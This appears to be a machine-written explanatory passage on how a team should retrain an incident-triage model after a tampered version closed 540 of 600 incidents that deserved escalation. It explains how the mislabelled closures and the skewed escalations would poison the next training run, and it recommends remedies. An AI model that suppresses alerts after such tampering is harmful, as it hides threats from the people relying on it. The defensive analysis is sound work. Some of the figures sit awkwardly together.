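Restoring the weights doesn't correct the records from the affected period. Over the three months, 600 T incidents deserved escalation, and the altered model closed 540 of them. If the next training run labels closed incidents as harmless, 90% of the T incidents that deserved escalation in that period will have the wrong label, and the new model will learn to close T incidents without any tampering.

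Leaving out the closures, as Sophos does, isn't enough either. The altered model escalated 594 T incidents in those months, and only 60 of them were real. Only 10% of the T incidents in the training data would therefore be real, compared with 52% in healthy months. Google explains that examples drawn from what a filter lets through are biased, because they leave out what it blocks. It suggests exempting about 1% of traffic from the filter and training on that instead.

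Missing examples can do as much damage as wrong labels. The clinical networks with a hidden rule were trained on correctly labelled data that included no request in which that rule applied alone. A team that deletes the 540 mislabelled incidents without replacing them risks the same result.

For T, the team should therefore discard the model's closures from the affected period and use the reopened incidents with the reviewers' labels. It should add T incidents from healthy months and any closures that people had already judged in an audit sample. It should also recalculate T's investigation rates from these decisions, or the new model will start with rates distorted by the old model's closures.

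The team should keep some of the reopened incidents out of the training data and use them to test the new version. The model that caused the damage closed all of these incidents, but a model with the usual 2% miss rate should close only about two of every 100 that reviewers confirmed as real.
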